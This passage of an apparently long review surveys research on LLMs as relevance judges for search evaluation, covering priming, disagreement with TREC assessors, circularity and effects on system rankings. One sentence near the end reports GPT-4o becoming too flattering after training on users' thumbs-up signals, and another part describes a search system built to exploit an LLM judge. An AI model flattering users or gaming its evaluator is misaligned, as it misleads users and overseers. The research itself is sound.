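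Mohtadi and Demartini's most surprising result was that the LLMs' bias was smaller on the isolated pairs and varied less between queries, while most of the systematic disagreement was in the dense groups. They had expected ambiguous and unusual pairs to be among the isolated ones and to cause the most disagreement.

This makes sense if dense groups contain many passages that say nearly the same thing about a query's subject. A judge then has to decide which of a dozen similar passages contain an answer, and a slightly different standard changes many labels at once. An isolated passage may be isolated because it is about something else, which makes it easy to reject. On this reading, borderline passages are ordinary rather than unusual.

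The choice of coefficient may also contribute, since AC1 rises as relevant passages get rarer. The isolated pairs may simply contain few of them.

### Too generous and too strict at once

The findings that LLM judges read definition queries strictly but are lenient in general come partly from different models. Before the highlighting test, Saha and colleagues used the same prompt to have three models label whole articles as relevant or not. The non-relevant articles in this table come from the top 100 of the merged ranking. Each cell gives the results for 2009, then 2010.

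| Model | Relevant articles accepted | Non-relevant articles rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% / 94% | 30% / 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% / 72% | 78% / 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% / 64% | 81% / 83% |

Llama accepted most articles, while the two OpenAI models rejected many in which people had found something useful. In these collections, any highlighted text, however short, made an article relevant. A model that accepted an article only if the whole article answered the query would reject many articles that counted as relevant. This would explain the OpenAI models' strictness, although Saha and colleagues don't report whether the rejected articles were the ones with little relevant text.

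One judge can also err in both directions. Suppose an LLM raises the grades of a quarter of the passages that people graded 0 and lowers the grades of half of those they graded 2 or 3. With the Deep Learning track's mix of grades, it would overrate about 14% of all passages and underrate about 10%. Counting errors alone would make it look lenient, even though a good passage is twice as likely to be underrated as a bad one is to be overrated. UMBRELA's record looks somewhat similar. Over five years, it misgraded only about a quarter of the 0s but more than half of the 2s and 3s.

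Mohtadi and Demartini chose the queries with the most uneven agreement, so strictness may be less common over all queries than among their examples. Even on those queries, LLMs made errors in both directions. For "axon terminals", the endings of nerve cells, they rejected useful descriptions and sometimes accepted passages about terminals in finance. LLMs can accept a passage with no answer because its words match the query, or reject a real but loosely worded answer because they interpret the query narrowly.

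### Grades that depend on the rest of the batch

An LLM can grade several passages in one request, which saves money by sending the instructions only once. But a passage's grade may then depend on the passages before it. Chen and colleagues tested this with passages that assessors had graded 2. They put the same passages, in the same order, after a run of 3s in one request and after a run of 0s in another, and repeated this 20 times for each of the ten queries.

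Averaged over the ten queries, the models gave these grades to the passages that should have received a 2:

| Model | After four 3s | After four 0s | After eight 3s | After eight 0s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

The first two columns of grades are for batches with four test passages and the last two for batches with eight. In nearly every case, the judges graded the test passages lower after good passages than after bad ones. Psychologists call this threshold priming, and a 2013 experiment had found the same effect in human assessors. GPT-4o, the best judge of the four by other measures, was the most affected. For the query "how long is life cycle of flea", its average grade was 0.88 after four perfect passages and 1.74 after four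 irrelevant ones, which is roughly the difference between "related" and "highly relevant".

The exceptions are small. Llama 2 70B showed a slight, barely statistically significant reversal in the longest batches. On the Medicare query, GPT-4o gave slightly higher grades after four perfect passages than after four irrelevant ones.

Grades for passages with an unclear or buried answer are probably easy to shift because the definition of a 2 relies on words such as "some" and "a bit". A vague answer looks like no answer when it follows four exact ones. But Chen and colleagues tested only passages with a human grade of 2, so they couldn't show that these grades shift more easily than those of clear cases.

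In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 49 queries from 2021 and 2022 and included passages with a human grade of 1. They told GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models to imitate people with different personalities, on the theory that some personalities are less prone to threshold priming. They then counted how often the difference between the two contexts shrank across eight combinations of human grade and batch length.

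Imitating a very agreeable person reduced priming in all eight combinations for both Llama models and in none for GPT-3.5. Imitating an emotionally stable person reduced it in six of the eight for every model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the labels became more accurate. Less priming doesn't guarantee greater accuracy, because a model that gave every passage a 2 would show no priming.

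Priming can't explain UMBRELA's errors, because UMBRELA grades each passage in a separate request. It could affect newer judges that grade passages in batches, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in its main test. But real batches mix good and bad passages, so the effect should usually be smaller than after a run of only 3s or only 0s. Neither priming study included a model from 2025 or 2026. Outside search, though, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that seven of eight LLM judges changed their scores when they could see an earlier score, so context may still affect newer models.

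### What the query leaves out

Like the overnight passage about e-bike batteries, some of the passages that LLMs rejected may have no single correct grade when the judge sees only the query. For "wedding dress alteration cost", an LLM that rejects a passage for lacking figures is right if the searcher is drawing up a budget, but wrong if the searcher wants to know why a quote is so high.

For "regimento interno" (rules of procedure), the Brazilian auditors also had to decide how to grade later acts that had amended the court's rules, and they could reasonably disagree. Fernandes and colleagues explain that one auditor might consider every such act relevant, while another might give full marks only to the rules themselves and call the amendments partially relevant.

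If missing information causes much of the disagreement, LLMs should do worst on the items that also divide people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found this in studies of text labeling in general. LLMs agreed much less often with people, and less often with each other, on texts that two people had labeled differently. For most models, a small change to the prompt was also more likely to change the label on those texts. The paper attributes much of the disagreement between LLMs and people to ambiguity in the texts or the labeling instructions rather than to errors peculiar to LLMs.

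Ambiguity only partly explains the errors on search results. GPT-5 mini disagreed with the Brazilian auditors on about half of the documents that all of them had called irrelevant, and those documents were not ambiguous to the people who knew them best. Saha and colleagues gave their models a full description of the need behind every query, which is the obvious way to clarify a vague query. GPT-4.1 mini still rejected 39% of the relevant articles in the 2009 collection, and Llama accepted 70% of the highly ranked non-relevant ones.

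## When an LLM and a human rater disagree, who is right?

Suppose an LLM gives a 1 to the overnight passage about e-bike charging ("it's always full by morning"). Whether that is a mistake depends on whose opinion counts, and researchers use at least four standards.

| Standard | Who or what decides | Grade for the overnight passage |
|---|---|---|
| The searcher's own view | The person who typed the query, say a commuter | 2, because the bike will be ready in the morning |
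| The topic author's label | An assessor who made up the query, say with a lunch stop in mind | 1, because "by morning" doesn't help with lunch |
| A majority of experts | Three people who see only the query and give a 2, a 1 and a 1 | 1 |
| The written guideline | The official grade definitions | 1 or 2, depending on whether "by morning" is "some answer" |

In their paper on Bing, Thomas and colleagues use the first standard, or the second if there was no real searcher. Any other judge, human or machine, can at best match this "gold" label. They report that LLMs agreed with real searchers' labels more than any group of human labelers did, and that lightly trained crowd workers agreed least. This is strong evidence for LLM judges in general, but it is an overall result from 2023 and doesn't show how the LLMs did on partial answers.

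Most other studies, including those that use the Deep Learning track, have no gold labels, and Parry and colleagues treat different experts' grades as "equally plausible". When an LLM disagrees with one of these labels, it is disagreeing with a rater's guess about what the searcher wanted. Researchers have brought in further judges to find out whether the LLM or the rater was wrong.

### Three experts and the widest disagreements

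In *Revisiting Human-vs-LLM judgments using the TREC Podcast Track*, Mansour, Culpepper and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs regrade 18,284 query–segment pairs from 2020 and 2021. The segments are automatic transcripts of two minutes of podcast audio, and they often start mid-sentence and contain errors. One TREC assessor had graded all the segments for each query, with access to the audio and the surrounding text.

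The LLMs were GPT-4o and four smaller open models from the Mistral, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The prompt included a full description of the searcher's need. Mansour and colleagues tried three versions of it on a tenth of the pairs and kept one that told the models to be strict, because its ratings agreed best with TREC's. They also merged the top two grades, leaving a scale from 0 to 3.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
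|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 9,386 | 8,897 |
| Assessor gave a 0, every LLM gave a 2 or 3 | 234 (2.5%) | 1,014 (11.4%) |
| Assessor gave a 2 or 3, the LLMs gave a 0 | 11 | 28 |
| Search systems compared | 28 | 27 |
| Kendall's tau between human and LLM rankings | 0.79 to 0.85 | 0.41 to 0.62 |
| Rank-biased alignment, which gives the top ranks more weight | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.84 to 0.90 |

In 2020, the three best systems kept their places. In 2021, the best system fell four to six places, depending on the LLM, the third-best fell up to ten, and the 15th-place system rose into the top five.

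Mansour and colleagues randomly drew 22 of the 826 pairs on which the assessor and the majority of the LLMs were more than two grades apart, meaning one gave a 0 and the other a 3 on this scale. Three senior search researchers read TREC's guidelines and then graded these 22 pairs independently. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for each pair of judges.

| | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | TREC assessor | LLM majority |
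|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.67 | 0.73 | −0.66 | 0.71 |
| Expert 2 | | 0.82 | −0.77 | 0.86 |
| Expert 3 | | | −0.55 | 0.77 |
| TREC assessor | | | | −0.76 |

The experts agreed with the LLMs about as well as they agreed with each other, and they clearly sided against the assessors.

The negative alphas are less dramatic than they look. If two judges give a 0 and a 3 to every one of 22 items, alpha is −0.95, however well they judge other items. The published −0.76 suggests that some of the gaps were smaller than the description implies. An expert who sides with the LLMs on such an item also disagrees with the assessor, so the last two columns largely reflect the same choices. But the selection of items doesn't explain which side the experts took. If the assessors and the LLMs had each been right half the time, the experts' alphas with both should have been about equal.

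Twenty-two pairs is a small sample, and the way Mansour and colleagues chose them limits the result even more. The 826 disputed pairs are less than 5% of the total, and a segment that gets a 0 from one side and a 3 from the other is hardly borderline between neighboring grades. The comparison also sets one person against a majority of five models, so a single mistake by the assessor was enough to put a pair on the list, while at least three models usually had to make the same mistake. The experts' verdict therefore shows that TREC's labels contain some glaring errors, but not that one LLM is more accurate than one assessor on an ordinary segment, let alone on a partial answer.

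If most of the 1,014 rejected segments were relevant, the official 2021 ranking is less trustworthy than the LLM's, and the tau of 0.41 is not evidence that the LLM judged badly. However, the LLMs' labels seemed to favor systems that match query words. With Mistral's labels, the BM25 baseline rose from 18th place to 9th in 2021 and from 16th to 11th in 2020. Since query words are known to mislead LLM judges, some of the 1,014 may be the LLMs' mistakes.

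### An independent judge for cited passages

A larger study of disputed labels, *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), compared GPT-4o's labels with those of NIST judges on a different task. Systems in the track wrote answers and cited a passage for each sentence, and judges decided whether the passage supported the sentence fully, partly or not at all.

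Support is different from relevance. The battery-care passage deserves only a 1 for the query about charging time, but it fully supports the sentence "E-bike batteries should be stored at room temperature." A passage can also answer the query perfectly but fail to support the sentence that cites it. TREC still evaluates the two separately, according to Upadhyay and colleagues' overview of the 2025 track. A support judge has both the sentence and the cited passage and doesn't need to guess what a searcher wanted, which removes one of the main reasons for disagreement about relevance.

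On 22 topics, the NIST judges labeled 6,742 sentences without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and they chose the same label as GPT-4o for 56% of them. On another 14 topics, they saw GPT-4o's label first and agreed with it on 72% of 4,165 sentences. Some of that increase may come from judges deferring to GPT-4o.

Thakur and colleagues then sampled about 15 disagreements per topic, 537 in all, and had another person judge them afresh.

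| How the NIST judges had worked | Independent judge matched NIST | Matched GPT-4o | Matched neither | Kappa with NIST | Kappa with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 31% | 51% | 18% | −0.03 | 0.29 |
| With GPT-4o's label in view | 37% | 52% | 11% | 0.07 | 0.27 |

These disputes are much closer to borderline than the podcast ones. In the from-scratch condition, the two labels were one step apart in 83% of disagreements, so one of the two judges had chosen "partial support". GPT-4o did better than the NIST judges on such cases, but the independent judge still rejected about half of its labels. Across all from-scratch sentences, including those where GPT-4o and the NIST judges agreed, its advantage is roughly nine percentage points (20% of the 44% in dispute).

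Even this advantage may not be due to better reading. In the disputed sample, the NIST judges chose "no support" 47% of the time, GPT-4o chose "partial support" about half the time, and the independent judge chose "full support" half the time. GPT-4o's usual answer fell between the strict group's and the generous judge's, and a judge in the middle will tend to match the generous one more often than the strict group does, however carefully it reads. Another independent judge, as strict as NIST's, might have agreed with NIST more often than with GPT-4o.

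Thakur and colleagues also read some of the disputed cases and found clear errors on both sides. The human judges overlooked supporting statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes rated a sentence as fully supported, seemingly because they already knew it was true. GPT-4o treated police and security specialists as the same, missed unsupported claims at the end of a sentence, and rated passages as partial support when they only shared the sentence's theme. This last error resembles a known one in relevance grading, where LLMs give a middle grade to a passage that is on topic but useless.

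### Shared accuracy or shared errors

Fröbe and colleagues reported at the 2025 SIGIR conference that LLM judges agree with one another more than they agree with human assessors. The three LLMs that graded the Brazilian court's documents did the same. LLMs may judge every passage by the same standard, in which case people's slips and personal interpretations would account for the difference. LLMs are also trained on much the same text and often get the same prompt, so they may instead be making the same mistakes.

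We can't decide between these explanations from agreement alone, because LLMs that share mistakes can agree often enough to look like excellent judges. Suppose two LLMs each give the wrong yes-or-no label to 20% of passages. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 68% of the passages. If they agree on 90%, both must be wrong on the same 15%, which is three quarters of each one's errors.

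Thakur and colleagues also gave the disputed sentences to Llama 3.1 405B, with the same prompt GPT-4o had received. In the from-scratch condition, Llama's kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60, compared with 0.29 for the independent person. Llama's kappa with the NIST judges was −0.20. Like GPT-4o, Llama chose "partial support" about half the time. If the two models had agreed only because they were right, a careful person should have agreed with GPT-4o about as often as Llama did. Much of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from a shared tendency to choose the middle label.

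The podcast results fit the optimistic explanation better, since the experts agreed with the LLMs as well as with one another. The two findings are compatible. When one side grades a segment 0 and the other grades it 3, someone has usually made a plain mistake, and several models and three experts seldom all make the same one. When a sentence is partly supported, the label depends on how much support a judge requires, and models can share a threshold that people don't use.

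LLMs can also share errors on easy cases. All three models gave higher grades to some documents that every Brazilian auditor had called irrelevant, and Yu and colleagues describe the overrating in their tests as a bias across models, not random variation. The experiments in which researchers planted query words in useless passages are especially informative because a model that gives random words a 3 is wrong by any of the four standards.

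### The answer key as a ceiling

Even an LLM judge that is right more often than the assessors may be a bad source of truth. The best-known argument for this comes from Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. Soboroff helps to run TREC at NIST, and is also one of the authors of the support study. His argument has four steps:

1. A search system predicts which documents are relevant, and so does a judge. Retrieval and evaluation are the same problem.
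2. To evaluate a system, researchers declare one set of predictions, the labels, to be the truth. A ranking that puts all the documents labeled relevant first gets a perfect score, and no ranking can score higher.
3. A system that is better than the labels must sometimes disagree with them, and it loses points when it does.
4. If an LLM wrote the labels, that LLM is the best performance anyone can measure. The systems under test probably use the same model or, before long, a better one.

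Soboroff acknowledges that the third step applies to human labels too. Assessors make mistakes, and a second assessor evaluated as if they were a search system would get less than a perfect score. He concludes that "super-human" results on such benchmarks are measurement error. But he considers human performance a sensible ideal, because search systems exist to extend what people can do. It is much harder to justify using a particular model from a particular year as the ideal.

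In an experiment published in 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues showed that wrong labels can make the best search systems look like the worst. They replaced TREC's labels with documents drawn at random from the pool. Other researchers later explained the result. In one year of TREC, an average of 11 systems had retrieved each relevant document, compared with three for each irrelevant one, so the relevant documents in a random draw were mostly ones that many systems had found. The best systems got no credit for finding documents that the others missed.

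Errors in the answer key do cap a perfect system's score, but this limits measurement less than the argument suggests. If the key is wrong about 10 of 100 passages, a perfect system agrees with it on 90. A system that is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the key's, agrees on about 74, so the key still ranks the two correctly. Only a system that reproduces the key's mistakes can outscore the perfect one, and an exact copy of the key would score 100. An imperfect key therefore does the most harm when the systems under test make the same errors as the judge.

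Soboroff allows some exceptions. An LLM can write the labels if it has more information about relevance than the systems being evaluated, for example because it was fine-tuned on human labels for the same queries. It could also look for an assessor's mistakes, but it shouldn't just suggest another grade, because people tend to trust computers too much. He also accepts LLM labels as noisy training data.

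### When the judge is part of the system

Some search systems already copy the LLM judge. The dispute over whether LLM labels can replace human ones began when *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments* (2024), by UMBRELA's developers and others including Soboroff, concluded that UMBRELA's labels could replace fully manual ones for comparing systems. The main evidence was a tau of 0.89 between the rankings that the two sets of labels produced for 75 systems in the 2024 RAG track. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalyzed the data and found that tau fell to 0.51 among the 20 best systems, where researchers most need to tell systems apart. That comparison uses only 27 manually judged queries, so some of the drop may be noise.

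Clarke's team had also entered a system designed to exploit an LLM judge. It collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o grade them using a prompt similar to UMBRELA's, and then had it compare the best ones in pairs. The system ranked fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under the human labels.

In a simulation, Clarke and Dietz went further and re-ranked every system's results by UMBRELA's grades before scoring them. Scored with human labels, the systems consistently improved, so UMBRELA's grades clearly contain information about what people find relevant. But when UMBRELA also did the scoring, its ranking of the systems moved away from the human one:

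| Systems compared | Tau before re-ranking | Tau after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not given | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 |

The −0.40 means that seven of the ten pairs among the top five systems swapped places. The best systems are nearly alike once the same judge has re-ranked all the systems, and 27 queries can't separate them reliably, so the swaps are less worrying than the scores. Twelve systems got an nDCG above 0.95 from UMBRELA, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.68 to 0.72 from people, so a developer who trusted UMBRELA would think there was almost nothing left to improve.

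This problem is called circularity. Faggioli and colleagues had raised it in 2023, along with two reasons why it might not matter: the judge might take too much computation to run inside a search system, or it might have information that the system lacks. They noted that the first reason fails if the system uses the judge only to reorder a few top results, which is what Clarke and Dietz then did. The second reason is similar to Soboroff's exception, but it doesn't apply to UMBRELA, which is given only the query and the passage.

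Clarke and Dietz also make the more basic claim that only people can supply a gold standard, because only people carry out the tasks that search is for. In their view, LLM grading is just another ranking method, even if it matches human labels closely.

### Disagreement does not show who is wrong

Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, from Microsoft and RMIT University, answered these objections in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (2026). They distinguish two gaps. A score measures the gap between a system and the evaluation. The size of the gap between the evaluation and what searchers want determines how valid the evaluation is. A low tau between human and LLM labels shows that the two evaluations differ, but not which is further from what searchers want.

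By this reasoning, the system that ranked fifth with UMBRELA and 28th with people does not by itself prove that UMBRELA was wrong. The track's queries came from Bing's logs, so the NIST assessors were judging other people's searches, as the LLM was. Clarke and Dietz require labels to come from a person carrying out a real task, which would disqualify many of the human labels in this field. To show that the LLM is the worse judge, its critics would need to compare both with labels from the people who did the searching. Bing's earlier comparison of that kind favored the LLM.

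The reply doesn't remove the problem of circularity, and Thomas and colleagues don't say it does. They agree with Soboroff that an evaluation has to reflect what the searcher wants better than the system does, or it can no longer measure the system's quality. In the past, researchers ensured this by giving the evaluation more time, a fuller description of the task, and human judges. They think banning LLM judges would be a false solution because it would leave the quality of the remaining evaluation unexamined. They would accept that systems may eventually reach the maximum score, and then improve the evaluation until it can tell them apart again.

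One recommendation is to test any judge, human or machine, against gold labels. Where those are scarce, researchers can make a search system worse on purpose, for instance by inserting off-topic documents, and check whether the judge scores the results lower. Bing has tested relevance labels this way by switching off features such as spelling correction. The method works better for obvious failures than for partial answers, since someone still has to know which of two results is worse.

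Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues that LLM judges should be tested against fresh human labels on current systems in every round of evaluation. A judge may have agreed with people on last year's systems, but most of those systems didn't contain such a judge. Once developers see that it works, they build it into their systems, and the old result no longer applies. She thinks safeguards such as hidden labels, varied prompts and combinations of several LLMs don't last, because developers can build those into their systems too.

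The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Clarke and Dietz wrote *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), on the validity of LLM evaluations, with Craswell and Sanderson, who also co-wrote the 2026 reply. Both sides want LLM judgments regularly checked against human judgments. They differ mainly on whether any competent assessor can provide those judgments or only someone who had the information need.

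For borderline results, even the searcher's label may not settle who is right. People contradict themselves when they grade the same text twice, and Thomas and colleagues add that real users' verdicts can reflect the wrong thing. OpenAI, for example, gave too much weight to users' thumbs-up signals for GPT-4o, and the model's responses became too flattering. Thomas and colleagues advise researchers to define what they want to measure before they collect labels, and to state how judges should treat ambiguous cases. The official grade definitions don't state whether an upper limit such as "by morning" answers a question that begins with "how long". Until someone decides that, a 1 and a 2 are both defensible for the overnight passage, and adding judges would only show which reading is more common.

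## Do borderline errors change which search system looks better?

A comparison of search systems can be correct even if many labels are wrong. In the LLMJudge challenge, the judge that ranked systems most accurately had a kappa of only 0.18 on the four-grade scale. Whether errors on borderline results change the comparison depends largely on how evenly they affect the systems.

Take the top ten results of two invented systems for one query. System A returns six relevant results, one borderline result and three irrelevant ones. System B returns five relevant results, four borderline ones and one irrelevant one. Human raters count no borderline result as relevant, so precision (the share of the ten results that are relevant) is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. An LLM judge agrees with the raters on everything else but accepts a share r of the borderline results. On average, it gives these scores:

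precision of A = (6 + r) / 10

precision of B = (5 + 4r) / 10

B overtakes A when 5 + 4r is greater than 6 + r, which happens once r exceeds one third.

| Share of borderline results accepted | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| None, like the human raters | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| One third | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Half | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.90 |

If A had also returned four borderline results, the LLM would have added the same amount to both scores, and A would have stayed 0.1 ahead for any value of r.

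A strict judge can reverse the order too. In the LLMJudge test, GPT-4o with UMBRELA's prompt accepted only 46% of the relevant passages. At that rate, A's extra relevant result counts for 0.46 of a result on average, so B overtakes A once the LLM accepts about 15% of the borderline results (0.46 / 3). GPT-4o accepted 10% of all the passages that people had rejected, and it presumably accepted near misses more often.

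The choice of measure can also change which system scores higher, even with perfect labels. Suppose each result earns points equal to its grade, which is 2 for relevant and 1 for borderline. If we ignore the order of the results, B wins by 14 points to 13 on the human labels.

### Why many errors cancel out

Researchers average scores over dozens of queries, which removes much of the random error. Suppose a judge's random errors shift each system's precision up or down by about 0.1 on each query. The error in the difference between two systems is then about 0.14 on a single query, but only about 0.02 on the average of 50 queries. An error of 0.02 is too small to change which system looks better if they are 0.1 apart, but it could if they are 0.01 apart.

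Averaging over queries doesn't cancel the judge's errors if one system consistently returns more borderline results than the other. If a lenient judge's scores put the wrong system ahead, adding queries would only make that result look more certain.

Errors that affect all systems at the same rate preserve the order but shrink the differences. If an LLM accepts 46% of the relevant results and 10% of the others, no matter which system returned them, precision becomes:

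precision with LLM labels = 0.10 + 0.36 × precision with human labels

A system with a precision of 0.6 now scores 0.316, and one with 0.5 scores 0.28. The ranking is still right, but the gap has fallen from 0.1 to 0.036, which is harder to distinguish from noise.

### Ranking a whole field of systems

TREC's 2024 RAG track put this to the test with 77 runs from 19 teams, a run being one system's ranked results for all the queries. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared four ways of labeling the results:

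- NIST assessors graded the passages without help.
- UMBRELA graded them alone.
- UMBRELA filtered the passages, and assessors graded what remained.
- UMBRELA proposed grades, and assessors corrected them.

UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors, but its labels ranked the runs in nearly the same order as theirs. The tau of 0.89 means that about one pair of runs in 18 changed order. Agreement was high on nDCG for the top 20 and top 100 results, and on recall, the share of all known relevant passages that a run found in its top 100. UMBRELA's leniency must have affected the runs evenly enough to leave most comparisons unchanged.

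Human help did not bring the ranking closer to the fully manual one, and Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that it may add cost without obvious benefit. But there was little room for improvement. In an earlier TREC study, tau was about 0.94 between rankings of the same systems based on different people's labels, so even a second team of assessors might not have done much better than UMBRELA. The finding also covers only the ranking, and assessors who corrected UMBRELA's grades may have produced better labels without changing the order of the runs.

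Fernandes and Pereira point out that the rankings for individual queries agreed less well. The same thing happened in the 2025 track, where TREC used a group of newer models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, and gave them the same list of sub-questions as the assessors. In their overview of that track, Upadhyay and colleagues compare human and LLM scores for 46 runs on 22 long requests. Agreement was strong when they averaged each run's scores over all the requests, but there was much more scatter when they looked at the requests separately. Agreement was also better for the top 100 results than for the top 30, probably because errors are more likely to cancel out in a longer list.

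As in the LLMJudge challenge, good rankings came with weak agreement on individual labels. In a separate task that year, five groups submitted 36 sets of relevance labels, and the best sets reached agreement fractions of only 0.30 to 0.34 with the assessors. The comparison is loose because the participants' own judges produced those labels, not TREC's group of models.

### Close contenders

A high tau for a whole set of systems is fairly easy to achieve because most pairs differ widely in quality. Any sensible judge will rank a good neural system above a badly configured one, and each such pair raises tau, but the best systems are much harder to tell apart.

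In the 2024 track, Clarke and Dietz found a tau of only 0.51 among the 20 best runs. The run that UMBRELA ranked first was fifth in the human ranking, and the run that people ranked first was sixth in UMBRELA's. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* reports a milder version of the same pattern on older data, where LLM labels broadly preserved the order of the systems but the top ranks changed more.

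In the scores published for 2025, people and LLMs ranked the same ten runs highest on nDCG for the top 30 results, and agreed on first and second place. But they ordered 11 of the 45 pairs within those ten differently, which gives a tau of 0.51. Ten of those 11 pairs were among the runs that people had placed fourth to ninth, whose human scores all lay between 0.644 and 0.657. Because there were only 22 requests, another team of assessors might well have ordered those six runs differently too.

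Among the top 20 runs of 2025, tau was about 0.8, far higher than in 2024. The newer models or the written sub-questions may have helped, but the runs, queries and grading scale also differed.

Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) conclude in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* that LLM labels rank the best systems in the Deep Learning track unfairly. They used rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1, and set it to concentrate on the first three or four systems. The table compares rankings based on human labels with those based on GPT-4's.

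| Year | Tau, nDCG | Top-rank overlap, nDCG | Top-rank overlap, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| 2020 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 2021 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| 2022 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 2023 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

A higher tau does not reliably mean more agreement at the top ranks here. The year 2020 has the highest tau but the lowest overlap on nDCG, while the year with the lowest tau has one of the highest overlaps. Average precision, which treats results only as relevant or not, does worse than nDCG in every year. We would expect this if many errors are near the cut point, where a one-grade mistake changes whether a result counts as relevant.

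In 2020, 46 of the 59 runs changed position on nDCG, and across the five years some runs moved more than 40 places.

A serious weakness of these comparisons is that people and GPT-4 labeled different queries. In 2019, for example, the human ranking came from 43 queries and GPT-4's from another 157. Some systems do better on some queries than on others, so the rankings would have differed even if GPT-4 had graded exactly like the assessors.

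### Missed improvements and false ones

Researchers normally call one system better than another only if the difference is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a large one. Otero and colleagues tested every pair of runs for significance. When they scored the runs with nDCG, 54% to 94% of the pairs that did not differ significantly under human labels differed significantly under GPT-4's labels, depending on the year.

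This was partly because GPT-4 had labeled more queries, which makes small differences easier to detect. When Otero and colleagues drew equal numbers of queries, the rate fell to between 36% and 67%. GPT-4's labels also missed 6% to 17% of the differences that were significant under human labels, and a few runs accounted for many of these misses.

A test that finds no significant difference between two systems doesn't show that they are equal, so the extra significant differences that Otero and colleagues treat as false positives may be real. Suppose one system really is better, by an amount that a test on 50 queries detects half the time. If the test is run on two separate sets of 50 queries, with perfect labels for both, then whenever the first run misses the difference, the second still has a 50% chance of detecting it. That would count as a "false positive" rate of 50%, even though the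 difference is real. Rates of 36% to 67% are therefore not good evidence that GPT-4's labels produce false differences.

Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling*, avoided this problem by using the same queries for people and LLMs. They had nine LLMs grade the top ten passages of all 163 runs from 2021 and 2022, and compared each pair of runs from the same year on nDCG. The table gives the results for six of the LLMs, with 2021 first in each cell and 2022 second. Steepness is how quickly scores fall from the best run to the worst, as a percentage of the human figure.

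| Judge | Kendall's tau | Same winner, significant for both | Significant for only one | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 / 0.92 | 73% / 77% | 7% / 6% | 115% / 112% |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 / 0.89 | 71% / 74% | 8% / 10% | 97% / 90% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.91 / 0.87 | 69% / 73% | 10% / 12% | 92% / 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.90 / 0.88 | 69% / 73% | 10% / 11% | 73% / 76% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.85 / 0.78 | 62% / 64% | 17% / 21% | 56% / 71% |
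| Llama 3 8B | 0.85 / 0.82 | 62% / 65% | 18% / 19% | 39% / 41% |

In nearly all the remaining pairs, neither people nor the LLM found a significant difference. The worst outcome is when people find one system significantly better and the LLM finds it significantly worse. Among the 6,903 pairs, this happened once with Claude 3 Haiku, once with GPT-3.5 and seven times with Llama 3 8B. It never happened with the more capable models.

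Most of the LLMs missed real improvements more often than they reported false ones. Their scores for the systems were closer together than the human scores, as expected from the precision formula above if a judge makes the same errors on every system. A developer who relied on such a judge would be more likely to reject a good change than to adopt a bad one. Testing on more queries could reveal some of the missed improvements, and LLM labels are cheap enough to make that practical.

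GPT-4o was the exception. Its labels exaggerated the differences between runs, so they rarely missed an improvement but sometimes showed one that people did not find. The precision formula doesn't rule out this exaggeration for nDCG, which divides each score by the best score possible with the same labels. Generous labels raise that best score too, so they can either widen or narrow the differences between runs.

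For GPT-4, the figures from Alaofi and colleagues also put an upper limit on the rate of false improvements, which worried Otero and colleagues. If every pair in the "only one" column were a false improvement, the rate would be about 28% for 2021 and 38% for 2022. Otero and colleagues' rates for those years were 36% and 45% with equal numbers of queries. The true rates on shared queries are probably well below the limit, since some pairs in that column must be missed improvements.

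### Which systems gain from an LLM judge

Significance tests account for random variation between queries, but not for a judge that consistently favors one kind of system. LLM judges may well favor keyword systems, which return passages containing the query's words whether or not the passages answer the query. That would make keyword systems resemble system B, and planted query words are known to raise LLMs' grades. The BM25 keyword baseline also rose several places in TREC's podcast data when LLMs did the grading.

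Alaofi and colleagues found that LLM labels raised the scores of both traditional and neural systems, but the percentage increase was nearly twice as large for the traditional ones, most of which rely on matching words. The traditional systems were also weaker, and weaker systems return more non-relevant results for a lenient judge to overrate. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared the 13 traditional runs from 2021 with five neural runs that had about the same scores from human labels. The traditional runs still gained more with most of the LLMs, though by a smaller margin, and five neural runs are too few to settle whether the type of system matters.

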